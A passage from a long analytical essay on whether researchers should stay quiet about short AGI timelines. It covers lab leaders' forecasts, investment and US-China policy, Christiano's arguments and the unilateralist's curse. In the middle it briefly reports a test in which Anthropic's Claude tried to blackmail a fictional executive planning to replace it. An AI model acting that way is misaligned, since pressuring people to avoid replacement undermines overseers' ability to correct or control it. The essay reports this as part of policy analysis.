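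OpenAI's claim three days later was narrower and easier to check. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had set a goal of building a system with the abilities of a "research intern" by September 2026, as The Decoder reported. On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had met the goal by its own measurements. OpenAI defined this as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while "people still set our research priorities". This falls short of AGI on any of the leaders' definitions. It may still matter more than Brockman's remark to someone worried about a race, because an AI that speeds up AI research could bring later advances sooner.

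That month, Amodei called for a slower pace in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, "is starting to happen across the industry". He had earlier predicted a date for powerful AI, but here he described a process that he thought had begun.

OpenAI's leaders made similar statements through the end of the year. At an event in Abu Dhabi, Altman said that AI had mostly not been as smart as the smartest scientists at the start of 2026 but was now mostly smarter, according to 24tv.ua's *Сем Альтман переконаний, що штучний інтелект перевершив найрозумніших учених світу*. On November 30, he and Brockman published an essay on keeping people in control, summarised in Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. The essay proposes limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people, which makes sense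 only if superintelligence is within reach. At an Amazon conference in December, Altman said the next generation of models would be "like the smartest thing in the universe", as quoted in TechRadar's *The rate of change has really been astonishing*.

The table sets out the main statements in order. Only Legg attached a probability to his.

| Date | Speaker | Statement | What it refers to | Kind of claim |
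|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2011 | Legg | Mean of 2028, mode of 2025 | Human-level AGI | Dated, but then distant |
| Feb 2023 | OpenAI | "AGI could happen soon or far in the future" | AI "generally smarter than humans" | Important and possible |
| May 2023 | Hassabis | "a few years, maybe within a decade away" | Human-level cognitive abilities | Near |
| May 2023 | Altman, Brockman, Sutskever | "conceivable" within ten years | AI above expert level in most domains | Possibly near |
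| Oct 2023 | Legg | 50% by 2028 | AGI | Near |
| Oct 2024 | Amodei | "could come as early as 2026" | "Powerful AI" | Possibly very near |
| Jan 2025 | Altman | "we know how to build AGI" | AGI "as we have traditionally understood it" | Know-how, no date |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | Late 2026 or early 2027 | "Powerful AI" | Near |
| March 2025 | Hassabis | Five to ten years | All the complicated capabilities of humans | Fairly near |
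| Aug 2026 | Altman, in Infobae | Before the end of 2026 | A system he would call AGI | Imminent |
| Sept 2026 | Brockman, in Siegler | "we are now in the AGI era" | A "gray, fuzzy thing" | Arrived, informally |

### When the matter became public

If the already-public argument depends only on the claim that AGI is possible and important, lab leaders had made that claim by 2015. If it depends on a claim that AGI might come within about a decade, the leaders of all three companies had made one by the end of May 2023. If it depends on a lab leader claiming to know how to build AGI, that claim dates from January 2025. *Planning for AGI and beyond* is a poor choice of turning point in all three cases, because OpenAI's firm claims in it were not new, and the new claims that spring came from later texts.

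Karnofsky and Campos had both given their advice by the end of January 2023, and almost every statement by a chief executive that AGI was near came later. Anyone who argues that the leaders' words made Karnofsky's and Campos's caution pointless at the time has to rely on Legg's blog, OpenAI's launch and other early remarks.

Altman's recollections suggest that those early remarks convinced few people. He wrote in *Reflections* that when OpenAI started "very few people cared", and that most of those who did care thought it had no chance. Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* reports him saying that when ChatGPT launched, most people still believed AI was out of reach. In January 2025 he was "pretty confident" that everyone would see what OpenAI saw "in the next few years", which implies that he thought some people did not see it yet. Altman was not measuring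 public opinion, and founders like to remember being doubted, but his recollections are consistent with what Gooen observed about governments in 2021.

This leaves supporters of the already-public argument with an awkward choice. They can say that silence stopped protecting anything once the first lab leaders had spoken, in 2011 or 2015, but then the later statements changed nothing and the researchers' mistake was to start keeping quiet at all. Or they can say that the statements of 2023 to 2025 made the difference. In that case, Hassabis, Amodei and Altman added to the hazard by discussing something already public, and another speaker might add to it too.

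A supporter can reply that these men ran the companies and could see unpublished results, so a forecast from one of them was news in a way that an outsider's repetition of it would not be. This reply is reasonable, and it may be right for forecasts. It is less convincing for a researcher who has also seen unpublished results, or whom listeners trust more than a chief executive.

The claims that AGI has arrived are a further complication because they use the term for something less dramatic than what the researchers who kept quiet feared. Those researchers mostly worried about AI that could do nearly everything people can and might escape human control. Altman had predicted that AGI would matter less than people thought, and by September 2026 Brockman was treating it as a feeling about an era. An official who heard both of them and noticed that his ministry still ran much as before could reasonably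 conclude that AGI had arrived and was manageable. If a researcher then told him that the AI he should worry about was still two years away, Brockman's announcement would make that warning harder to believe.

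## Who took notice, and whether statements or products caused it

People can pay a lot of attention to AI without believing that AGI is near. A bank may buy customer service chatbots, and a voter may fear losing her job to AI, even if neither expects AGI soon. The researchers who kept quiet worried that investors and governments would take AGI seriously enough to race to build it. Some investors and governments were already racing by 2025, but they started at different times and gave different reasons.

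### Investors and rival companies

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it gained a million users in about five days. Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI the following January (Bove, 2023, *OpenAI founder Sam Altman says he can imagine ways that ChatGPT ‘breaks capitalism’*). OpenAI did not publish *Planning for AGI and beyond* until late February, and Hassabis and Altman gave their timeframes in May. Microsoft therefore committed its money before nearly all the statements in which a lab's chief executive called AGI near.

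ChatGPT doesn't explain everything, because Microsoft was extending an existing partnership. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, described a shared ambition to "democratize A.I. as a new technology platform", which could refer to AGI but fits a profitable product at least as well. A few people rich enough to fund a rival lab had taken notice years before any lab had a popular chatbot. Bove writes that Altman and early investors including Musk and Peter Thiel set out to counter Google's growing dominance of AI after it bought DeepMind for $500 million.

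Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025. By early 2026 they had announced $650 billion of AI spending for the year, according to Brookings. After their first-quarter results, the planned total was about $725 billion, Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). In July Amazon raised its own plan to about $220 billion, according to Fortune. The four companies planned to spend about nine times what Levin and Maas thought a national effort on the scale of the Moon landing would cost in a year.

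Not all of this money is a bet on AGI. Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic and leads its policy work, told a House committee in June 2025 that for two and a half years every frontier AI company had underestimated how much computing power it needed. That period began around the end of 2022, just after ChatGPT's launch. Clark has an interest in describing demand as huge, but his account is plausible. A company with more customers than it can serve has a reason to build data centres even if its directors think AGI is decades away.

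The increase also shows that an audience can react more strongly after it starts paying attention. In 2025 any large investor knew about ChatGPT and could read the leaders' forecasts, yet the four companies planned to spend $315 billion more the next year. Even if every investor has heard of AGI, another forecast or product could still persuade some to invest more.

Executives in other industries also talk about AI often. Butters (2026), in *Highest Number of S&P 500 Earnings Calls Citing “AI”*, counted 337 large American companies that mentioned AI on calls with investors between mid-March and mid-June 2026, against a five-year average of 164. Insurance Journal's *AI Chatter Hits Record on European Earnings Calls Across Sectors* (2025) reports a record 1,788 mentions on European companies' calls in one quarter, and links technology firms' interest to the emergence of DeepSeek, a Chinese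 start-up, that January. Both counts are of "AI", not "AGI". The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) finds that about 95% of what executives say about AI and productivity concerns future gains, but a manager can expect AI to cut costs without expecting AGI.

### The American government

On November 19, 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, called for a national race to acquire AGI through a "Manhattan Project-like program". In *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the commission proposed multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also proposed that the secretary of defense give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which would put the project among the nation's priorities. The commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people across all cognitive domains, but added that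 they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is a much higher standard.

The commission supported its advice with a long account of the rivalry with China in chips, computing power and cloud services, not with evidence about when AGI would arrive. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" (Martina and Tong, 2024). Michael Kuiken, who had put the idea to his fellow commissioners, told Axios (2025) that "AGI seems to be the direction that everyone is headed" and that the United States had to get there first. He said Americans should assume that China might surprise them at any time. When Axios asked about losing control of AGI, he acknowledged "risks along the way" but still chose what Karnofsky calls the competition frame, saying he would rather the American government had AGI than the Chinese.

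Kuiken's "everyone" probably includes the AI companies, which had said for years that they were trying to build AGI. Those statements may have given the commission its goal, even though its members talked mostly about China. *Bipartisan Report Recommends Manhattan Project Approach to Develop Advanced AI Systems* (Rinko, 2024) mentions the recommendation alongside Altman's and Musk's view that AGI could arrive in 2025, but the journalist, not the commission, made that connection.

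A sudden leap in products does not explain the timing well. The newsletter Hyperdimensional, which doubted the Manhattan Project comparison, noted disputed reports from those weeks that the next models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had fallen short of the companies' expectations. It also named Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* as a different possible source of the comparison.

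The Biden administration had been thinking about a race for longer. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a strategy of using chips to keep China from reaching AGI first. It names people and organisations that appear to have shaped the administration's thinking, including Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and the research organisations CSET and RAND. Karnofsky's Open Philanthropy funded both. Access to officials does not prove influence, and Open Philanthropy could have funded research without wanting a race. But if Transformer is right, officials learned about AGI largely from advisers, and chief executives' public remarks were only part of what reached them.

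A House hearing in June 2025 offers better evidence that the leaders' words reached legislators (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025). Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi cited a press report that OpenAI's chief scientist had wanted to "build a bunker before we release AGI", and used it to argue for a bill requiring AGI to be aligned with human values. In the same speech, he said China was making an all-out push to dominate AGI. Clark repeated Anthropic's dates for powerful AI and told the committee that America could win the race to build it, but that winning would not be enough without safety. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reports that another member, Dusty Johnson, suspected the day's testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members".

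The members were also reacting to products and experiments. They talked at length about DeepSeek, and Clark described a test in which Anthropic's Claude tried to blackmail a fictional executive who planned to replace it. Mark Beall, who had helped launch the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, traced his concern to 2018, when he saw a popular book about machine learning on the shelf behind Xi Jinping during a televised speech. He took it as "a very clear sign" that China's leaders were serious about AI.

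*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) found that participants in the Senate's Oversight of AI hearings of 2023 and 2024 overwhelmingly represented technology companies. Yet few members of Congress seem to have adopted the companies' view of AGI. For *What Washington Says About AGI*, an online analysis, one AI model searched for every member's public statements and another scored them. Roughly 20 members appeared to take AGI seriously, and the search found no substantial quotes about AI from 151. The head of CeSIA used a looser test and counted more members, but still less than a tenth of Congress.

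The AI-generated scores are noisy, and politicians do not always say what they believe. But the list is useful because it also describes what concerned each member. Of the 21 it names, about six worried only or mainly about losing an AI race to China. Other members raised more immediate concerns at a lawmakers' meeting on AI described on Rep. Dave Min's official website: federal workers' use of chatbots with sensitive data, pornographic images of real people, and energy use.

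### The Chinese government

A demonstration prompted an early reaction from Chinese officials. In May 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat China's top player of the board game Go. Two months later China's State Council issued a plan to make the country a leader in AI by 2030. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission says that Chinese commentators call the match a "Sputnik moment" and that ChatGPT surprised China's AI industry again in late 2022.

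Specialists disagree about whether Chinese policy aims at AGI. The newsletter High Capacity notes that the 2017 plan mentions AGI only once, in passing, and that the recent "AI+" initiative, which promotes AI use across the economy, does not refer to it directly. In April 2026, Chan told a House committee that AGI was not Chinese policymakers' goal (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*). According to Brookings, Chinese companies also talk about AGI less than American ones do, although the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba are exceptions.

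*AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Jamestown Foundation, 2025) interprets much of the same record differently. It treats the 2017 plan's call for AI with "strong generalization capabilities" as an early commitment to general intelligence. It also argues that Xi's 2018 Politburo speech presupposed AGI ambitions, although he did not use the term. This reads a lot into the speech, since a government might want AI that generalises better simply to run more kinds of factory. Counting mentions of AGI has limits too, because a state that intended to race for AGI might not announce it.

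American executives' forecasts seem to have had little visible effect in Beijing by 2025. AEI, a Washington think tank, reported on a discussion that spring at which Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon asked why the labs' claims hadn't already done more to destabilise relations between the US and China (AEI, 2025). He said that if he were Xi, he would find even a tenuous American lead "nearly intolerable". The panel largely left his question unanswered. Perhaps Chinese leaders had heard the claims but didn't believe them, or thought that adopting AI quickly mattered more than inventing AGI first.

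Xi did hold another Politburo session on AI in April 2025, but it came a few months after DeepSeek released R1. The Jamestown Foundation calls R1 the first Chinese model that many people saw as a credible frontier breakthrough. Interest in AGI may have grown since then. That June, Lu (2026), a scholar at a Shanghai research institute, described AGI in *A Comparative Study of the Divergent Paths to Artificial General Intelligence* as once again a central theme of research and policy debates.

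### Other governments and the public

There is much less evidence about other governments. AGI barely appears in the submissions to the UN's dialogue on AI, which gives a rough idea of how seldom organisations raise the subject unprompted but does not show what legislators believe.

In polls collected in Axios' *AI terms skyrocket in company earnings calls* (2025), Pew found that more than half of Americans were worried about the future effect of AI in the workplace, and Gallup found that three in four viewed AI negatively. Existing software could explain these views, so the polls don't measure how many people think AGI is close. The public matters less to the attention hazard than investors and ministers do, since few voters can fund a lab, though many together can push a government to act.

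### Statements, products and fear of a rival

The table sets the main decisions against the products and statements that came before them.

| Date | Decision or event | Products before it | Leaders' statements before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | China's national AI plan | AlphaGo's victory, two months earlier | Legg's forecast and OpenAI's launch |
| Jan 2023 | Microsoft's $10 billion investment | ChatGPT, two months earlier | Few about timing |
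| Nov 2024 | US commission's call for an AGI programme | ChatGPT, two years earlier | Forecasts from all three labs |
| April 2025 | Xi's Politburo session on AI | DeepSeek R1, a few months earlier | Altman's claim to know how to build AGI |
| June 2025 | House hearing | DeepSeek R1 and newer American models | Anthropic's forecast of late 2026 or early 2027 |
| 2026 | Four companies' plan to spend $725 billion | Several years of growing demand | Many forecasts, and some remarks playing AGI down |

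The predictions of May 2023 could not have persuaded Microsoft to invest that January, although its executives may have heard similar predictions in private. After 2023, products and statements arrived together, so the dates are less useful for separating their effects. Progress inside the labs also contributed to both, by making the leaders more confident and the products better. Investment could therefore have tracked the leaders' statements closely even if those statements influenced no investors.

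Cases that involved only statements or only a demonstration are more informative. Between 2015 and 2021 the labs talked about AGI but had no product that most people used, and Gooen found that governments hardly reacted. In 2017 China issued a national plan within two months of a demonstration by a program that only played a board game, which people could find impressive without believing any executive's forecast. These cases suggest that demonstrations attract more attention than statements. But there are only a few of them, and China had been trying for decades to catch up in advanced technology, so it might have issued a similar plan anyway.

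Statements can still affect how people respond to a product once they notice it. Someone who sees a chatbot write an essay may think of it as a better search engine, and may think of it as a step towards AGI only because the company's chief executive says so. The commission asked for AGI rather than better chatbots, and Kuiken thought everyone was headed towards AGI. ChatGPT may have made the labs' ambitions believable to him, and he may have taken the goal of AGI from their statements.

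American officials most often gave a third reason, China. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) dates talk of a US-China race to AGI from ChatGPT's release. It notes that the Trump administration seemed more sceptical about AGI at that point but still treated AI as a contest that only one country could win. It concludes that China did not appear to be racing towards AGI. If so, Helberg and Krishnamoorthi were reacting to a race that China had not joined. Lab leaders can encourage fear of losing to China by talking about AGI, but so can think tanks, Chinese products and books.

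Products were therefore probably the main reason investors and Chinese officials took notice. Lab leaders' statements mattered more to the commission and the House committee, though much of their interest came from fear of China.

### If products did most of the work

The already-public argument could be right that the case for silence had ended but wrong about the cause. Researchers who kept quiet about short timelines could not have stopped anyone from using ChatGPT. If ChatGPT brought in the investment they feared, silence could prevent much less by early 2023, whatever the chief executives said afterwards. Karnofsky and Campos gave their advice when ChatGPT's effect on investors was only just becoming visible.

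This version also lets supporters avoid the awkward choice of when the leaders' words made the difference, since words of any kind may have mattered less than both sides assumed. But a product shows people only what AI can do now, so a forecast that a much more capable system is three years away can still change the plans of someone who uses ChatGPT every day.

Several audiences remained unconvinced by either the statements or the products. Most members of Congress had not publicly treated AGI as a serious prospect, and those who had were divided between fear of AGI and fear of losing to China. Many executives who praise AI to their shareholders may see it only as a way to raise productivity. Most governments outside the United States and China showed little sign of planning around AGI. Campos's worry about a country like France applies to any of them that could afford a large project.

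China is the most serious case because it has the money, the engineers and a history of national technology programmes. If Chan was right in April 2026, its leaders had still not made AGI their goal, despite the success of ChatGPT and DeepSeek and years of AGI predictions from American executives. A researcher who convinced them that AGI was close could help start the race that American officials already believed they were in.

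## How much one more voice adds once the leaders have spoken

According to step 3 of the already-public argument, one more person saying AGI is near adds nothing to the hazard. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano (2023) argued in detail for a weaker claim, that more excitement about AI adds little. Paul Christiano ran the Alignment Research Center at the time, and its ARC Evals team (now the independent organisation METR) tested what AI models could do. He wanted the team to publish more of its results, although he knew this might attract investment in AI. He was therefore discussing measurements of existing systems, and did not discuss whether researchers should publicise AGI forecasts or what lab leaders had said.

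### Why Christiano expected little acceleration

In July 2023 many people were already trying to scale up AI as fast as they could. Christiano thought they were straining the supply of computing power, investment and trained scientists, so each new enthusiast sped up scaling less than the one before. To him, policy seemed to respond more to consensus and clarity.

He also expected outsiders to learn more than insiders from test results. People who work with language models every day already know roughly what the models can do, so those who do most to speed up AI would learn least. He also suspected that people who worried about acceleration were overestimating the effect of individual causes. Progress depends on chips, talent, funding, customers and research ideas. The causes he heard people blame, such as new recruits, popular products and media attention, often seemed to explain "way more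 than 100%" of the variation in its pace.

Christiano estimated that the benefits of sharing information about capabilities were 5 to 10 times the harm from acceleration, though he called this "a wild guess". If he is right, the harm is small enough to justify publishing but is not zero. His estimate therefore supports the weak version of the already-public argument and contradicts the strong one.

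He also gave less weight to the harm of speeding up AI because a speed-up now may cause a slowdown later. A company that raises its spending early has less room to raise it again, and researchers who make the easy improvements now leave harder ones for later. He applied this mainly to language model agents, which use a language model to carry out a task in several steps. For each day that better agents speed up AI today, he guessed that slower progress later would offset about half a day, and he was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days.

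He valued a day of that later time at perhaps two days now, and in many cases much more, because he expected researchers and governments to work much harder on the risks once AI was very powerful. If a later day is worth exactly two days now, losing one day now and regaining half a day later cancel out, and if it is worth more, the world gains. If no time is regained, the world loses the day.

The half-day figure is hard to apply to general excitement about AGI, because someone who becomes convinced that AGI is near may well pay for hardware. In a footnote, Christiano points out that the average across all forms of progress must be zero, since speeding up everything by one day brings powerful AI exactly one day closer. He expected software to do better than this average and more and better computing hardware to do much worse.

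Christiano's guess about benefits doesn't carry over easily to a bare forecast either. A test result can show developers that their model has an ability they had taken no precautions against, and Christiano thought such underestimates were among the easiest ways for safety measures to fail. A researcher who says only that AGI is five years away gives developers nothing that specific to act on. The ratio of 5 to 10 may therefore be much too high for a forecast, even if Christiano was right that another enthusiast makes little difference.

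### What has changed since 2023

Christiano wrote before the spending of 2025 and 2026. The research group Epoch AI calculates in *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* that capital spending by five of the largest data centre companies grew by 70% a year after March 2023. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts four companies' spending at over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026. People who seemed close to their limits in 2023 had found ways to raise them.

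Some recent evidence still supports Christiano. In October 2026, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told analysts that "we still have demand that exceeds supply" (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion. Fitzgerald attributes the cut to other companies delivering capacity late, and another speech about AGI would not have sped up those deliveries.

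But the companies also need patient shareholders. Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13% that week, although its cloud revenue had more than doubled, and Amazon's fell by about 7%. Over the previous year, Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, had gone from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion. Investors have to decide whether the spending will pay off. A respected scientist who tells them that AGI is near gives them a reason to keep paying, even if everyone at Amazon is already as excited as they can be.

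METR's own work tests Christiano's view. ARC Evals' first published results, in 2023, gave only the number of AI agents that had completed each task, which made it hard to compare models. METR later published a chart that compares models by the length of task they complete about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take, and the line rises steeply. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes the chart as an obsession among AI researchers, Wall Street investors and industry watchers.

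Two online essays suggest that the chart has sped up AI. In *How to game the METR plot*, the writer suspects from "many anecdotes" that it has influenced significant investment decisions, but admits never having been in a boardroom. A former contributor to METR's tasks goes further, claiming in *measuring is not enough anymore* that such work is "both predicting and causing" the rise in AI's abilities. The essay compares the chart to Moore's law, the long-running forecast of steady progress in computer chips. Chip companies invested enough to keep up with the forecast because they expected their rivals to, and AI companies may now be doing the same.

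This evidence is thin, and AI companies could measure their own progress without METR. But the mechanism is plausible, and it weakens one of Christiano's reasons. He was reassured that test results mostly inform outsiders, but some of those outsiders control a great deal of money.

### A simple model of one more voice

Despite appearances, Bostrom's warning about salience is compatible with Christiano's claim. Bostrom claimed only that the added harm can be more than zero, and Christiano claimed only that it is small. A simple model with made-up numbers illustrates how they can both be right.

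Let *s* be the attention that people have already paid to AGI, and let the effort they put into racing be

R(s) = Rmax(1 − e^(−s)).

Rmax is the most effort that any amount of attention could produce with the money, chips and people available. With no attention there is no race. As attention grows, effort approaches Rmax but never reaches it. A speaker who adds 0.1 to *s* raises effort by Rmax(e^(−s) − e^(−s−0.1)).

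| Attention already paid | Ceiling | Effort added by 0.1 more attention |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Rmax | 0.086 Rmax |
| 3 | Rmax | 0.0047 Rmax |
| 3 | 10 times Rmax | 0.047 Rmax |

The same speech adds about one-eighteenth as much effort when attention is already at 3 as when it is at 0.1. The effect of a minor essay that adds only 0.001 to *s* shrinks by the same factor. This is Christiano's point. But if the ceiling has meanwhile risen tenfold, because investors have more money to commit and factories can make more chips, the speech adds about 55% as much effort as it would have at the start, so most of the apparent safety of speaking late is gone. If the ceiling had risen about 18-fold, the speech would do as much harm as at the start.

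As Bostrom points out, one more voice always has some effect. A researcher's contribution will always look tiny next to the whole race, but he should compare it with the good his own essay would do, which may also be tiny.

Spending figures cannot show where the world is on this curve, because they depend on both attention and the ceiling. Suppose racing effort started at its level at *s* = 0.1 and then quadrupled, as capital spending did in Epoch AI's data. If the ceiling stayed the same, attention must have risen to about 0.48, and one more speech would add about two-thirds as much as before. If attention stayed the same, the ceiling must have quadrupled, and the speech would add four times as much.

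### When the effect of another voice grows again

The model has one audience, but real audiences differ in how much they have heard. Suppose the people who could produce 95% of the possible racing effort have already reached *s* = 3, while those who could produce the other 5% are still at 0.1. A speech that adds 0.1 for both groups gets almost half its effect from the second group. That group may include the many ministers who have never seriously considered AGI, and Chinese leaders if AGI is still not their goal. A researcher can therefore do more harm by briefing a government that has heard nothing than by giving the same talk in San Francisco.

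Some audiences may also have a threshold, as states do in Levin and Maas's model. A minister might do nothing after four experts tell him that AGI is near, then fund a national project after a fifth does. No speaker knows whether he will be the fifth, but even a one-in-a-thousand chance of triggering the $50 billion project that Campos imagined adds an expected $50 million of spending to the race.

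Attention can fade too. If investors lose faith after a few bad quarters, *s* falls, and a speaker who restores their confidence has a larger effect than he would have had at the peak. How someone says a familiar thing can also matter. Bostrom uses the term "evocation hazard" for cases where a vivid description triggers mental processes that dry prose does not. An official who has skimmed ten forecasts of AGI may act only after a researcher describes what losing to China would be like.

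### Many voices together

A researcher who considers only his own contribution can reach a misleading answer even if his arithmetic is correct. Suppose thirty people have each added 0.1 to *s*, bringing it to 3. In this model, together they raised racing effort from zero to 95% of the ceiling. But if any one of them had kept quiet, effort would have been lower by only about 0.5% of the ceiling. The thirty individual effects add up to only about 16%, so they leave out most of the combined effect.

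This applies to the lab leaders, since each could say that the others would have talked about AGI anyway, and to researchers deciding whether to speak now. At *s* = 3, one speech adds 0.0047 Rmax and ten add 0.031 Rmax. No number of speeches can add more than about 0.05 Rmax, because only that much effort remains below the ceiling. So if audiences respond smoothly and the ceiling doesn't move, even many researchers speaking cannot do much more damage.

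If statements have an effect only once enough people have made them, a group can have a larger effect than its members would have separately. A government may ignore each of ten scientists who speak in different years but treat a joint letter from all ten as the settled view of the field. The benefits of speaking may also depend on a threshold, since Christiano thought policy was sensitive to consensus. Researchers who decide one at a time could therefore underestimate both the harm and the good they would do together, so they would need to consider what would happen if everyone in their position spoke.

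### How one speaker can end a group's silence

Researchers who decide separately also find it hard to stay silent as a group. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers groups in which any member can take an action that affects everybody. If each member acts on their own estimate of the action's value, the group will act too often, because the member who acts is the one with the highest estimate, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high. This unilateralist's curse can arise from honest errors alone, without selfishness or bias.

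In the model from "The Unilateralist's Curse", each of *N* people estimates the value of an action as its true value plus an independent random error. If *p* is the probability that one person mistakes a harmful action for a good one, the probability that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Then *p* is about 16%. The probability that somebody acts is about 50% with four people, 82% with ten, and over 99% with thirty. So if thirty well-meaning researchers each consider whether to tell the public about short timelines, at least one will almost certainly decide to, even if none of them should.

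Bostrom and colleagues give an example from nuclear physics. In 1939 Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could start an explosive chain reaction. He decided to tell nobody, and other physicists may have made the same choice. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which by this account set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project. Karnofsky expected talk of AGI to provoke the same fear of a rival that led Rotblat to speak.

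The curse fits secrets better than attention, because in the model it matters only whether at least one person acts. In the late 1970s probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, until staff at the *Progressive* magazine pieced the mechanism together and published it. After that, anyone else who kept it secret protected very little. If the nearness of AGI were a secret of this kind, the lab leaders would have given it away and step 3 would be true. But repetition builds attention, so a researcher's silence still limits attention after the leaders have spoken.

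### Whether the silence could have lasted

Scientists have sometimes held back as a group. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until they met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and broadly agreed on guidelines. Their agreement was explicit, and they had to keep it for less than a year.

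The researchers who kept quiet about AGI seem to have had no such agreement, and they had no end date for their silence. Legg had published his forecast as early as 2011. The founders of AI companies also had reason to speak because they needed to attract investors and recruit staff. The model leaves out such motives, since everyone in it acts for the common good. Restraint was therefore probably never stable, though even a temporary silence can delay a race. But the researchers should have expected from the start that the most optimistic or most ambitious people in the field would decide when the silence ended.

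Armstrong (2016) argues in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that institutions often limit the curse. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, even though rivals might have been more cautious, because later testing exists to catch the dangers. Armstrong expected the curse to matter most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and he named future AI as an example of all three.

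Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone. They can do this by requiring a higher estimate of an action's value before taking it. In a version of the model where both the true values and the errors follow a standard normal distribution, two people do best if each acts only when their estimate exceeds 0.54, and for four people the threshold rises to 1. People can also hold a vote, or act only if they think a majority of those able to act would approve.

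Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise the obvious objection that dissenters have often been right. They give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to the papers presumably thought that leaking them would do harm. They concede that the principle might not have improved history on balance, a concession that *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* stresses. They reply that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures. They also suggest that the vote could include outsiders, many of whom might have wanted Ellsberg to leak the papers.

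Another critic, in *rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, objects that people wrongly take the unilateralist's curse to affect agents of every kind. Bostrom and colleagues partly agree. They say that sufficiently rational people can allow for the curse without communicating, but they doubt that many real people can do the calculation.

If a vote decided whether a researcher with short timelines should disclose them, the result could depend on who voted. Safety researchers might vote for silence and the wider public for disclosure, since the public would bear the consequences of a race without having had any say in it. Lab leaders spoke publicly about AGI without waiting for either group to vote.

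### The survey of 2023

Christiano accepted a rule much like the principle of conformity. He thought small groups should not act alone against a consensus about risk, but he believed most AI safety researchers favoured sharing information about capabilities. He said he would become more sceptical of sharing if he learned that a majority of some relevant community opposed it.

Open Philanthropy soon collected some evidence on this. It was planning to fund research measuring what systems built from language models could do in the real world, and wanted to know whether going ahead would be a case of the unilateralist's curse. By early September 2023, one of its senior programme officers had sent a survey to 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time for several years on reducing existential risk from AI. Of the 30 who replied, 25 rated the plan positive or leaned that way, four had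 no idea, one leaned negative and none chose the plainly negative answer.

The replies were less enthusiastic than these totals suggest. Asked for their first instinct, 11 of the 30 respondents said they were torn or found the question complicated. One of the four with no idea feared that tests would create a false sense of security, and saw no workable plan for what to do if the tests revealed dangerous abilities. A respondent who leaned positive would have objected to spending $5 million on training a new model for the purpose.

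The 25 supporters were asked about funding measurements, so they did not endorse public forecasts of AGI. But the officer had told them that she expected the work to bring superhuman AI closer, and that one benefit would be convincing people that timelines were short, if they were. Most respondents were therefore willing to accept some acceleration in return for better evidence, knowing that the evidence might spread a belief that others wanted to keep quiet about.

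A commenter objected that an independent party should have designed and run the survey. The officer had a lot of influence over funding in the field, had apparently chosen the 47 people herself, and had opened her request by saying she wanted to launch the programme. The answers were not anonymous, as the survey form stated, so anyone hoping for a grant had a reason to be agreeable. The officer also disclosed that she was married to Christiano, and for that reason ARC Evals could not apply for the money. The 25 supporters would still be a slim majority of the 47 even if all 17 people who did not reply were opposed, but that majority would disappear if a few supporters had answered politely instead of frankly.

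## What the leaders' statements left undisclosed

Step 3 of the already-public argument fails if a researcher would reveal something that the lab leaders had not. When Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, he did not explain how, so a rival who believed him learned only that a solution existed.

A researcher could disclose a bare forecast, the evidence for it, the capabilities that AI still lacks, or techniques that might supply them. The leaders have disclosed much more of some of these than of others.

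| What a researcher might disclose | Example | What lab leaders had already disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Bare forecast | AGI is likely within five years | Nearly everything, with timeframes from all three companies by May 2023 |
| Evidence | Growth in computing power, or an unpublished test result | General trends, but few unpublished results |
| Missing capabilities | AI cannot yet remember what it learned last month | Broad headings |
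| Techniques | A training method that would give it such a memory | Almost nothing |

A researcher who repeats the leaders' forecast may still draw attention to AGI but reveals nothing new. The argument that the information is already public is therefore strongest for forecasts, and it hardly applies to techniques.

### Evidence for a forecast

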